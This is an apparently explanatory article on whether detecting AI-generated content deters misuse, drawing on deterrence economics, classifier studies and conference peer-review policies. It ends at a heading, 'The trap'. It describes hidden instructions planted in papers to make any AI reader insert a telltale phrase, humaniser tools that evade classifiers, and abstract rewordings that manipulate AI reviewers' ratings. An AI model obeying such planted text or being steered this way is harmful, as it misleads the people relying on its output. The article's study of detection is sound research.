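# Does detecting AI-generated content deter its misuse? The evidence

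## How detection could deter misuse, and how one would know

AI-content detection means determining whether an AI system produced a given text, image, recording or video. Interest grew in the early 2020s, when generative models began to produce work that people often could not distinguish from a human's. Universities, journals, courts, music services and social networks now use some form of detection. They hope to curb misuse, meaning use of AI that breaks a rule or deceives someone. Examples include a reviewer having a chatbot judge a colleague's paper and a spammer posting a thousand fake product reviews generated by AI.

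Detection lets an institution throw out the AI-generated content it finds. Its defenders often claim that it also deters misuse, meaning that people who expect to be caught refrain from misusing AI because they expect a penalty or expect to gain nothing. Deterrence has to work before any detector runs, so it depends on people's beliefs about the detector at least as much as on how well it works. Even an accurate detector deters nobody if nobody has heard of it, while many people may be deterred, at least for a while, by a bad detector they fear.

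### Ways of telling AI content apart

A classifier is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. It is itself a machine-learning model, trained to pick up small regularities that separate machine output from human output. It needs no help from the company behind the AI, which makes it the easiest detector to adopt, but it yields only an estimate. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, doubts that even a false-positive rate of 1% would be good enough for spam filtering or education. (The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly flags as AI-made.)

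A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into its output so that someone can recognise it later. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a text watermark usually works by using a secret key to bias those picks, so that certain words turn up slightly more often than they otherwise would. To check a passage, the developer computes how probable its pattern of words would be without the watermark. The method depends on randomness in the choice of words. As Srinivasan explains, a children's story allows plenty, computer code allows less, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence allows none. Each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, and the developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, loses control over what the copies produce.

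Signed provenance data is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file with a cryptographic signature. Cameras can attach such records as well as image generators, so a record can also support a claim that a photograph is real. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, suggests pairing the record with a watermark, because a robust watermark is more likely than the record to survive when an image moves between platforms. Since the record can be lost this way, its absence proves very little about where an image came from.

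The hidden-instruction trap suits documents that people are supposed to read for themselves. The organiser adds text that human readers cannot see, instructing any AI given the document to include a telltale phrase in its answer. A reviewer who feeds the paper to a chatbot and pastes back the result also submits the phrase. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set such traps in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers with papers of their own under review had broken its rules on AI. Reviewers are unlikely to write the phrase by accident, but those who use a chatbot can delete it if they read the output carefully.

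Account tracing relies on the AI company's knowledge of which account asked for what. The company can close an account whose requests look like fraud or propaganda. It could also store everything its model produces and check whether a suspect item closely matches any of it. NIST mentions this only in a footnote and adds that nobody has studied it extensively. Account tracing fails for anything that people generate on their own machines.

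Except for tracing, these methods give information about content but not about who made it. A penalty requires attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state produced the content. Attribution takes almost no effort in a classroom or a reviewing system, where work is submitted under a name, but it may be the hardest step for an anonymous video.

### What people do once a detector is in place

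Suppose a university announces that it will run a classifier over every essay. The announcement may deter a student who had planned to use a chatbot, so that she writes the essay unaided. Another student may turn to concealment, still using the chatbot but hiding it by rewording its sentences, translating them into another language and back, or paying for a humaniser, a commercial service that rewrites AI text so that classifiers no longer flag it. A third may switch to a chatbot the university cannot recognise, or to a human ghostwriter. This is displacement, in which misuse moves to another tool, place or method instead of stopping. Criminologists such as Barnes use the term for offenders who respond to a blocked opportunity by changing how they offend.

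Filtering means blocking, demoting or refusing to pay for detected content, whether or not anyone punishes its maker. For example, a mail service filters messages by moving them to a junk folder, and the senders may never find out. Filtering can protect readers completely without changing how much people send. It deters misuse only if makers notice that their content earns nothing and give up.

Account bans need separate treatment because they can reduce misuse without deterring anyone. If a company closes fifty accounts and the number of fake posts drops the next day, the drop may simply be due to the absence of those accounts. Criminologists call the equivalent effect of prison "incapacitation", and they have had great trouble separating it from deterrence in crime statistics. The effect probably wears off faster online, since banned users can open new accounts.

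### The basic calculation

Economists have a simple way of writing down when a threat should work. Suppose that misusing AI is worth b to someone, over and above what the honest alternative would bring. Let S be the size of the penalty in the same units. Let p1 be the chance that the penalty falls on a person who is guilty, and p0 the chance that it falls on a person who is innocent. Someone who misuses AI can expect b − p1 × S. Someone who abstains can expect −p0 × S, because a false accusation may still hit them. Misuse pays when b − p1 × S is greater than −p0 × S, which rearranges to

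b > (p1 − p0) × S

The right-hand side is the largest gain the threat can deter. With a penalty of 100 and a 30% chance that a guilty person suffers it, that gain is 29 if innocent people run a 1% risk of being punished, and 20 if they run a 10% risk. People whose gain lies between 20 and 29 would abstain in the first case but have reason to misuse AI in the second, even though the institution catches the guilty equally often. To restore the threat to 29, the institution would have to raise the penalty to 145. An innocent person's average loss would then be 14.5, compared with 1 in the first case.

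The dilution result is that false accusations weaken deterrence because they lower the reward for behaving well. If a detector flags innocent people as often as guilty ones, no penalty, however large, deters someone who decides by comparing the expected payoffs of misuse and good behavior.

p0 and p1 tend to move together. If an institution lowers the score at which its classifier raises a flag, it flags more guilty people and more innocent ones. Say p1 rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while p0 rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The threat is then worth 40, so the harsher setting deters more people than the careful one did, but each honest person is ten times as likely to be flagged. Deterrence in this model depends on the gap between the two chances, so a rise in false accusations weakens it when p1 rises by less than p0.

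Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the dilution result in a laboratory in Milan. Each student could take 10 euros from an anonymous partner and faced a fine of 10 euros. When every thief and nobody else was fined, 29.2% of students stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When every thief was fined but so were half of the honest students, 86.5% stole. In the last two conditions, stealing left a student 5 euros better off on average than not stealing, so the formula predicts that anyone who considers only the average will steal, as most did.

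The same experiment bears on whether false accusations do more harm than missed offenders. In a second round with 144 new participants, wrongly fining people led to more theft than letting thieves escape (91.7% against 75.0%). Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion. A wrongly fined honest person drops from 10 euros to nothing, whereas a fined thief drops from 20 to 10, and most people feel the loss of their last 10 euros more. When the experimenters changed the starting sums so that the losses hurt equally, the difference disappeared. The participants were students playing for small sums, and the error rates were far higher than any institution would acknowledge. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size at a false-positive rate of 1% is unknown.

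Henrik Lando, a professor of law and economics in Copenhagen, disputes the dilution result. He argues that it fails when the error is convicting the wrong person. Someone who decides not to rob a bank creates no robbery to investigate. He could still go to prison for somebody else's robbery, but he faces that risk whether or not he robs the bank, so it doesn't affect his decision. Lando accepts that the result partly holds when a court misjudges what the defendant did.

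AI detection includes cases on both sides of this line. A classifier that screens every essay can flag honest students as well as cheats, so abstaining does not remove the risk, and dilution should apply. Blaming the wrong classmate for an anonymous deepfake is closer to Lando's bank example. The innocent suspect is at risk because of what someone else did, and that risk gives him no reason to make a deepfake himself.

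False accusations may also change S. Part of any penalty is stigma, and Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less informative. Similarly, if everyone knows that the detector accuses honest writers, a finding of AI use carries less shame. But Rizzolli and Stanca recount an older argument by the economist Isaac Ehrlich that wrongful convictions can add to deterrence, because onlookers who cannot tell them from rightful ones may take every conviction as proof that offenders get caught. On that view, false accusations deter only as long as nobody recognises them as false.

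### Rival accounts of why people comply

The expected-penalty model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For people indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and penalty matters, so a 3% chance of losing 1,000 deters exactly as well as a 30% chance of losing 100. Since checking costs money, the cheapest policy is to check rarely and punish very hard. Becker knew that judges thought certainty mattered more than severity, but in his model that would be true only of offenders who prefer risk. Applied to AI, the model predicts that an institution can make up for a weak detector with a drastic penalty.

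Criminologists have mostly come to doubt that harsher punishment deters much crime. In *Deterrence*, Daniel S. Nagin restates the conclusion of his 2013 review that the certainty of apprehension deters and the severity of punishment adds little. His evidence comes from sharp changes in punishment. In Florida, offending showed no detectable drop at the age of 18, when people move to adult courts and face heavier sentences. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's law on third offences, which threatens 25 years or more in prison, was associated with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who already had two strikes, which Nagin considers a modest effect for so large a penalty. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, by contrast, the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail persuaded many people to pay, so a penalty has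 to be unpleasant to deter people but need not be severe.

Nagin's explanation is that much of the penalty of arrest is informal, because family, friends and employers react to it whatever the sentence. He also stresses that the probability of punishment depends on several separate probabilities, such as those of arrest and of conviction after arrest, and that equal increases in each need not have equal effects. Tyler's review for NSI (2024) of research on perceived risk ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Tyler cautions that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

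On this account, a visible rise in the chance of exposure should deter AI misuse more than a heavier penalty would, and a long delay between flag and outcome should weaken the deterrent. The comparison with street crime is loose, though, because people can see a police patrol but not a classifier. Their sense of the risk will therefore depend on announcements and on stories about who got caught.

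Both of these models concern whether a person offends, while restrictive deterrence concerns how they offend. The sociologist Jack Gibbs distinguished people who never offend because they fear punishment (absolute deterrence) from people who restrict their offending to lower their risk (restrictive deterrence). The criminologist Bruce Jacobs later divided restrictive deterrence into offending less often and offending more skilfully. In *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, Guan and Lo (2021) reviewed 34 studies covering both kinds. Drug sellers, for example, hide a sale in an elaborate handshake, bring their children along to look harmless, hold legitimate jobs as cover, or sell cannabis instead of heroin because the sentence is lighter.

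Students might adapt to AI detection in similar ways. A cautious student might use a chatbot for two paragraphs and write the rest, while a less cautious one might send the whole essay through a humaniser. Restrictive deterrence predicts that detection will reduce flagged misuse more than total misuse, and that the gap will widen as people learn. Most of the studies behind it are interviews with offenders, which are good evidence that people adapt but weak evidence of how much adapting reduces the benefit of enforcement.

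Situational prevention relies very little on punishment. Barnes summarises it as an attempt to make an offence not worth committing by raising the effort or the risk of detection, or by reducing the reward. In the formula, it reduces b. If a platform blocks a share q of the misused items, the gain falls to (1 − q) × b, so a scheme worth 50 is worth 5 once the platform blocks nine items in ten. The platform does not need to know who the sender is. If this account is right, misuse will fall wherever the gain disappears, even with no penalty, and will persist in, or move to, places where the gain survives. A sender with almost no costs is a problem for this account, because a tenth of the old gain may still cover the cost of another message, and he can make up the loss by sending ten times as many.

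Another tradition, closely linked with Tyler, explains compliance by norms and legitimacy. People follow a rule mainly because they think it right or accept the authority of whoever made it, and only secondarily because they fear a penalty. On this view, the quality of the rule and the fairness of its enforcement should matter more than the power of the detector. False accusations should do more damage than the formula implies, because they punish people who followed the rule. Surveillance might even reduce compliance. Rizzolli and Stanca cite a theft experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair, who concluded that the threat of a sanction may crowd out law-abiding behaviour. Rizzolli and Stanca's own results don't support the idea, since wrongful fines did no harm beyond their effect on incentives. But participants in a one-off game, unlike university students, have no institution to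 lose faith in.

These accounts can all be partly true, and of different people, but they imply different uses of a limited budget. On the expected-penalty account, one would raise the penalty. On Nagin's, one would make checks more frequent and more visible. Situational prevention would mean removing the reward, and the legitimacy account would mean explaining the rule and reducing false accusations first. A trial that varied one of these measures while holding the others constant would provide evidence about all of the accounts.

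### What a fall in flagged items can mean

Institutions usually judge their detectors by counting the items they flag. That count depends on how many AI-made items there are, how many of those the detector catches, and how many human-made items it flags by mistake.

| Situation | AI-made essays | Share of these caught | False-positive rate | Essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 300 | 80% | 1% | 247 |
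| Students use AI less | 150 | 80% | 1% | about 129 |
| Students hide it better | 300 | 40% | 1% | 127 |
| The vendor makes the classifier more cautious | 300 | 42% | 0.1% | about 127 |

The number of flags falls by nearly half in each of the last three rows, but misuse falls in only one. Displacement is even harder to spot. If 150 essays' worth of cheating moves from chatbots to ghostwriters, the AI count drops just as it would if those students had stopped cheating. Criminologists have the same difficulty with conviction statistics. Rizzolli and Stanca note that a rise in convictions may reflect more crime, more wrongful convictions or fewer wrongful acquittals, which is why they studied the question in a laboratory.

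*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared ICML reviewers who were banned from using AI with reviewers who were allowed to use it for limited purposes. Some of the reviewers were assigned to these policies at random. A classifier rated 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% under limited use. It did not rate the other 47.8% of reviews under the ban as human-written, yet only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used AI.

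Either figure could be wrong. The classifier may have misjudged honest reviews or flagged text edited with grammar checkers, which the ban permitted. The people who answered the survey may have been more compliant than the rest, or may not have answered candidly. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the level measured in either, because the same classifier rated both and its errors should partly cancel. They would cancel fully only if both groups had the same reasons to disguise AI use, but reviewers under the ban had more to hide. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that prohibitions mainly create incentives to conceal. Some of the 15-point difference could therefore reflect better concealment rather than less AI use, and random assignment does not rule that out.

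### Study designs that can separate the explanations

The easiest improvement is to run the same version of a detector over essays from before and after a policy, so that the vendor's updates can't explain a change in the results. The change could still come from writers hiding their AI use, or from newer AI models whose output an old detector may recognise less well.

To detect concealment, a study needs a second measure that the people being observed are not trying to evade. This could be an unannounced hidden-instruction trap, an undisclosed classifier, an AI company's usage records, or an anonymous survey. Traps miss careful users, company records miss the use of other companies' tools and open-weight models, and surveys miss people who lie. If flags from the announced detector fall while the second measure stays level, people are probably concealing their misuse. A fall in both is much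 stronger evidence that misuse has really declined. To detect displacement, a study needs to follow the same people to the places where they might have gone instead.

A study must also establish what caused the change. Studies of American states in the 1960s and 1970s compared crime rates with levels of punishment. Nagin explains that they could not establish whether punishment reduced crime, because crime also leads governments to change punishments. Likewise, the universities with the most AI cheating may be the first to buy detectors, and a simple comparison would then make detectors look like a cause of cheating. Better studies use a sudden change that affects some people but not others like them. The Richmond study, for instance, compared adults with juvenile offenders, whom the new sentences did not cover, and compared Richmond with cities that had followed similar trends.

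Random assignment is better still, provided that everyone faces the same rule and penalty and only the announced chance of detection differs. A trial that compares a ban with permission does not isolate deterrence, because its result also reflects whatever people do out of respect for rules. A threat can fail because nobody believes it or because people believe it and carry on. Researchers can distinguish these failures only by measuring belief, so it helps to ask participants what they think the chance of detection is. In one study that Nagin reviews, young men's estimates of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they came of age, but there was no convincing sign that their reported behaviour changed.

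Even a randomised trial can mislead if its subjects are not people. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon and colleagues (2014) put deliberately vulnerable computers on a university network and showed some intruders a warning about surveillance and legal penalties. The warning shortened break-ins but did not make them less frequent, which the researchers interpreted as restrictive deterrence.

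Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, repeated the trial on the same network for a year, adding only a group of computers that displayed meaningless text as long as the warning. This time the warning had no deterrent effect. Most of the sessions came from automated scripts. In a second year-long experiment, Vetterl used a puzzle to screen for humans and found that they were orders of magnitude rarer than earlier researchers had assumed. He suggests that the original result arose because such scripts search the computer's reply for a few expected characters, and a long message of any kind can push those characters out of the short stretch the script reads. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of tested programmes, now lists the banners as ineffective.

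Spam and fake social media accounts also run largely on scripts. A warning or a new label could change what the scripts do without anyone thinking about the risk, so a trial in those settings needs a placebo message and a way to count the humans.

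## From a detector's flag to a penalty

A flag costs nobody anything by itself. A student who has a chatbot write her essay suffers a penalty only if the classifier flags the essay, the marker reports it, and whoever hears the case finds against her. The chance p1 in the basic calculation is therefore a product:

p1 = f × r × u

Here f is the chance that the detector flags an AI-written item, r is the chance that someone reports a flagged item, and u is the chance that a reported case ends in a penalty. Researchers have measured f many times, and r and u far less often, even though a low r or u reduces the product just as much as a low f.

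### How often classifiers flag AI text

The best classifiers now make very few mistakes in telling unedited AI text from human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, peer reviews and news. Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a written instruction, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. Earlier general-purpose models lacked this ability. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written the text 55% of the time, which is little better than chance.

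The 97% is an average over many AI models, whereas a person who misuses AI usually relies on one or two. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new one from them. Pangram 3.3.2, a version the company has since retired, flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Two authors who used AI in the same way could therefore face an f of about 0.94 with GPT-5 and 0.20 with Muse-Glimmer.

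Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own classifiers to see how such gaps arise. A classifier trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the text from its next model, but the rate was only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Running a separate classifier for every model and flagging whatever any of them flagged caught nearly all the AI-generated text, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts.

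Text that a person wrote and AI polished is even harder to classify, and many rules allow such polishing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, March 2026) tested five detectors on peer reviews. The test used 3,499 human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier, along with reviews of the same papers that language models produced with varying amounts of human input. The table gives the share of reviews that each detector classed as AI-written in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

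| Detector | AI wrote the review from the paper | AI expanded a person's key points | AI polished a person's review | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first two are commercial products, and the other three are free methods that nobody should now rely on to enforce a rule. Even the commercial products classified about 3% of the polished reviews as AI-written. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their reviews with AI, as many conferences allow, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

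Both products also have a middle verdict, "Mixed", which the table counts as human. A conference that bans AI altogether could also penalize "Mixed" reviews, but it would still miss many light users, since Pangram labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews human rather than "Mixed". Penalizing "Mixed" verdicts also puts more honest people at risk. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reported that GPTZero's false-positive rate on university application essays rose about tenfold when "Mixed" verdicts and less confident verdicts counted as AI use.

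How much "polishing" changes a text depends heavily on the instruction given to the AI. When reviewers attach the paper or forget to tell the model to keep the content as it is, it sometimes adds its own points, and Pangram classed around 20% of reviews polished this way as AI-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found far higher rates for published abstracts that a model had "refined". Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues call these light edits, but their prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which is closer to rewriting than to correcting grammar. The two studies are compatible if they measured different amounts of AI involvement.

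The two studies are harder to reconcile on humanisers, although both used the same one, Undetectable AI. In the peer-review study, humanising cut the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram classed as AI from 100% to 44.6%. Pangram classed another 48.2% as mixed, so more than nine in ten still drew some suspicion. In the study of abstracts, fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites were still flagged after humanising. The abstracts were about half as long as the reviews, which gives a classifier less text to judge, and the software versions may also have differed, but neither study isolates the cause. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanised abstracts kept their original meaning, which would matter to anyone submitting one.

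Many universities use Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checking. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also runs an AI company, tested Turnitin's AI detector on 81 essays. The detector flagged none of the essays written entirely by humans. It often overestimated the AI-written share of an essay when the true share was 15% to 40%, and consistently underestimated it when the true share was 70% to 100%. Turnitin told the magazine that it does not report AI writing below 20% and tries to keep false positives under 1%, accepting that it will miss some AI text. It makes this trade-off on behalf of its customers.

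### The NeurIPS position-paper rejections

In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, required people to write the papers substantially themselves. Authors could use AI on the text only for small changes such as copy-editing, and had to declare what they had used. NeurIPS (2026) then ran the roughly 970 submissions through Pangram 3.3.2.

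Pangram cuts a paper into windows of text, classifies each window separately and reports the share it flags. With its standard windows of 250 to 350 words, it flagged at least 90% of the text in 42.7% of the papers. With windows of about 100 words, the same classifier flagged at least 90% of the text in only 12.7% of the same papers.

The organisers preferred the shorter windows because a few AI-written sentences may get a long window flagged. But a short window contains less evidence. When the organisers tested the detector on ten position papers written by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% with the standard windows. With 100-word windows, three fell below 90%, and with 50-word windows all ten did. The change that protected lightly assisted authors would therefore have let some wholly AI-written papers score below the strictest threshold, although ten papers are too few to estimate how many.

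NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review and with no ordinary right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored 90% or more. Another 79 scored at least 80% and showed another sign of a breach, such as an author with another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. A further 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90% with no other sign of a breach. Their authors could avoid rejection by producing a version history that showed a person had developed the substance.

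Most of the rejected papers probably broke the rule. When the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT appeared, all scored below 50%. Saha and colleagues add that their 3% error rate on polished reviews applies to roughly one window at a time. If such errors are independent, a paper that AI only polished will almost never have half its windows flagged. But they may not be independent, because a writing style that causes an error on one page may well cause another on the next.

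At NeurIPS, the same people ran the detector, made the accusations and decided the cases. Once a paper crossed the rejection threshold, r and u were close to 1, so the chance of a penalty depended almost entirely on f, which varied with the choice of window length.

The rejections so far provide little evidence about deterrence. The rule threatened rejection but did not mention a classifier, so authors may not have expected a check. With standard windows, the share of papers in the position-paper track with at least 90% of their text flagged rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026, despite the new rule. The share also rose in the conference's datasets and evaluations track, from 0.8% to 9.3%, so AI writing was spreading anyway, and nobody knows how far it would have spread in the position-paper track without the rule. Still, a written ban with a compulsory declaration left many authors undeterred.

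### What markers do with a flag

At universities, a detector's score rarely leads directly to a penalty, because a marker first sees the score and decides whether to report the student. Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education*, tested this step at a private university in Southeast Asia. They wrote 22 assignments with GPT-4, told it to simplify its language or add errors to avoid detection, and submitted them under an invented student's name among 963 genuine ones. The 15 markers knew to expect such papers and could see Turnitin's AI score for every submission. They formally reported 12 of the 22, or 55%.

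The score influenced the markers, but less than one might expect. They reported 8 of the 11 papers that scored 70% or more, 4 of the 9 that scored between 4% and 48%, and neither of the two that scored zero. One unreported paper scored 100%, and its marker praised its research and clear thinking. When the researchers asked afterwards about the unreported high-scoring papers, the markers said they had thought the papers were genuine. Some may also have dismissed low scores as noise, as they were used to doing with Turnitin's plagiarism percentages.

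The reporting rate may well be lower than 55% outside an experiment. In three cases, all with low scores and all from classes with ten or fewer genuine submissions, the marker recognised the paper as the planted one. Without those three, markers reported 9 of 19. The markers had also been asked to look out for AI, and accusing an invented student carries no risk of a painful meeting. On the other hand, the detector was new in April 2023, and markers have since had three years to get used to it. The sample is small and comes from one business school, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

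Later evidence is thinner. In *The AI Challenge* (2026), a survey of US faculty conducted in late 2025 by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, 78% said that cheating had increased on their campus since generative AI became widely available, while 27% had never had an integrity case involving AI in their own courses. Some of that 27% presumably had no cheating to report. *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* (Tobias, 2026) found that nobody at Durham University in England had referred an AI case to the Senate Discipline Committee since the 2023/24 academic year, though departments may have dealt with cases themselves.

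Reporting also takes work. According to the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, some instructors there treated a flag as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing or to look for firmer evidence. An instructor with 150 essays to mark may not have time for this.

### Whether the case stands

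Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. The vice provost, Davis, announced the decision in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026). According to the memo, 33% of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted the detector's result without other evidence. At most 67% therefore ended in a finding of responsibility. These figures exclude cases settled before a hearing.

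Davis also noted that the university had run 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024, and that a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. This is an estimate, since nobody checked which flags were wrong, and it assumes that humans wrote every assessment. If AI had written a tenth of them, the same rate would give about 1,337 false flags.

A flag should not settle a case, because the share of flags that are right depends on the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose that students hand in 1,000 essays, that AI wrote 100 of them, and that the detector catches 80 of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 80 of its 89 flags are right, or about 90%. With a rate of 10%, it flags 90 human essays, and only 80 of its 170 flags are right, or 47%. WSU's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* asks instructors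 whether a violation is "more likely than not". A flag alone would meet that standard at the 1% rate but not at the 10% rate, although the detector catches 80 AI-written essays in both cases.

The best classifiers wrongly flag well under 1% of purely human writing, but false flags remain a problem when students are allowed to polish their essays with AI. If 300 of the 900 honest students do so and the classifier flags 3% of their essays, it produces nine false flags, as many as a 1% rate would across all 900. Successful deterrence would also make flags less reliable. If the threat of detection cut the number of AI-written essays from 100 to 20, the detector would catch 16 of them and, at a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980 essays, so only 62% of its flags would be right.

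The faculty objected to the memo, saying that Washington State already banned cases based on the detector alone. On that reading, the 33% reflects instructors who broke the university's rule, and better preparation would have raised u with no change to the software. It might also have lowered r, because instructors who must gather evidence first will probably report fewer students.

The same trade-off could explain why success rates vary so much. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* reports that in 2023–24 Queen Mary, University of London, imposed penalties in all 89 of its suspected cases. Glasgow had imposed 78 penalties in 130 cases, with other investigations still open. A university where staff report only students who have practically confessed will have a success rate near 100% and may still miss most misuse. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related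 misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed misconduct procedures at all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions. Such evidence is harder to defeat with a humaniser, because a student who did not write an essay still has to explain it.

### What the links come to together

Taking 80% for the detector, 55% for the markers and 67% for the hearing boards gives

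0.8 × 0.55 × 0.67 ≈ 0.29

A detector that catches four cheats in five thus leads to a penalty for fewer than one cheat in three. The numbers come from different places and years, so the result is an illustration. It is also slightly too low, because the 55% is a share of all the AI papers, including the two that Turnitin missed. Markers reported 12 of the 20 papers with some AI score, and using that share raises the product to 0.32.

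With a penalty of 100, a 0.29 chance of being penalized deters anyone who stands to gain less than about 29. If the student switches to a tool that lowers f to 0.2, roughly the rate at which Pangram caught Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, that chance drops to about 0.07 and deters only those who stand to gain less than about 7. The steps after the flag can't make up the difference, because they apply only to flagged work. To restore the original deterrent, the university would have to quadruple the penalty, and Nagin's evidence suggests that such increases add little.

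Those chances are for a single essay. If attempts were independent, someone who cheated on ten essays would have a 97% chance of being penalised at least once in the first case and about a 50% chance in the second. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a humaniser that works once will probably work again, and a marker who trusts a student once tends to keep trusting her.

Official counts provide a check on the whole chain. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports figures the Guardian obtained from 131 UK universities. In 2023–24 there were 5.1 confirmed AI cases per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. If the chance of a penalty was 0.29 and each offender cheated once, about 18 students in every 1,000 misused AI that year. If 100 in every 1,000 did, an offender's chance of a penalty over the entire year was about 5%. Not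 every university used a detector, and some cases may have started from a marker's own suspicion. Even so, if more than 2% of UK students misused AI that year, a penalty was less likely in practice than in the illustration.

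## A randomised ban on AI in peer review

At universities, a detector loses much of its effect between the flag and the penalty. ICML, the machine learning conference that set hidden-instruction traps in 2026, had fewer steps between the two. Every submission had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, so the organisers could punish reviewers by rejecting their papers. They also chose at random which of some 1,900 reviewers could use AI, which permits a fairer comparison than counting flags before and after a new rule.

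Conferences have several reasons to restrict AI reviews. A reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot may breach its confidentiality, and the chatbot's ratings may be easy to manipulate. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had AI models review papers before and after a rewording of the abstract that left the science unchanged. The rewording cost about a dollar, and the most effective version raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale.

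### The two policies and the lottery

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using AI at all. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of past reviewers that led the organisers to change this. Of the 74 who answered, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing AI, so the organisers decided to run both policies side by side.

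The conservative policy banned AI at every stage of reviewing, except where it was built into a search engine or a spelling and grammar checker. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work, and to polish what they had written. They could not ask it to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors.

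Before assigning policies, ICML asked 16,824 reviewers for their preference. Of these, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and 49.9% would accept either. Authors could also insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. The organisers randomised only reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed limited use, assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use.

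ICML warned both groups in its published policy that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke the policy assigned to them. The reviewing website displayed the policy and repeated it beside every paper, and reviewers had to confirm on the review form that they had complied and understood the penalty. In a separate notice, ICML announced "cascading desk rejections" for abuse of peer review. A desk rejection is one that the organisers make without waiting for reviewers' verdicts. The organisers had said nothing about detection except that they planned to use automated tools.

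### The trap

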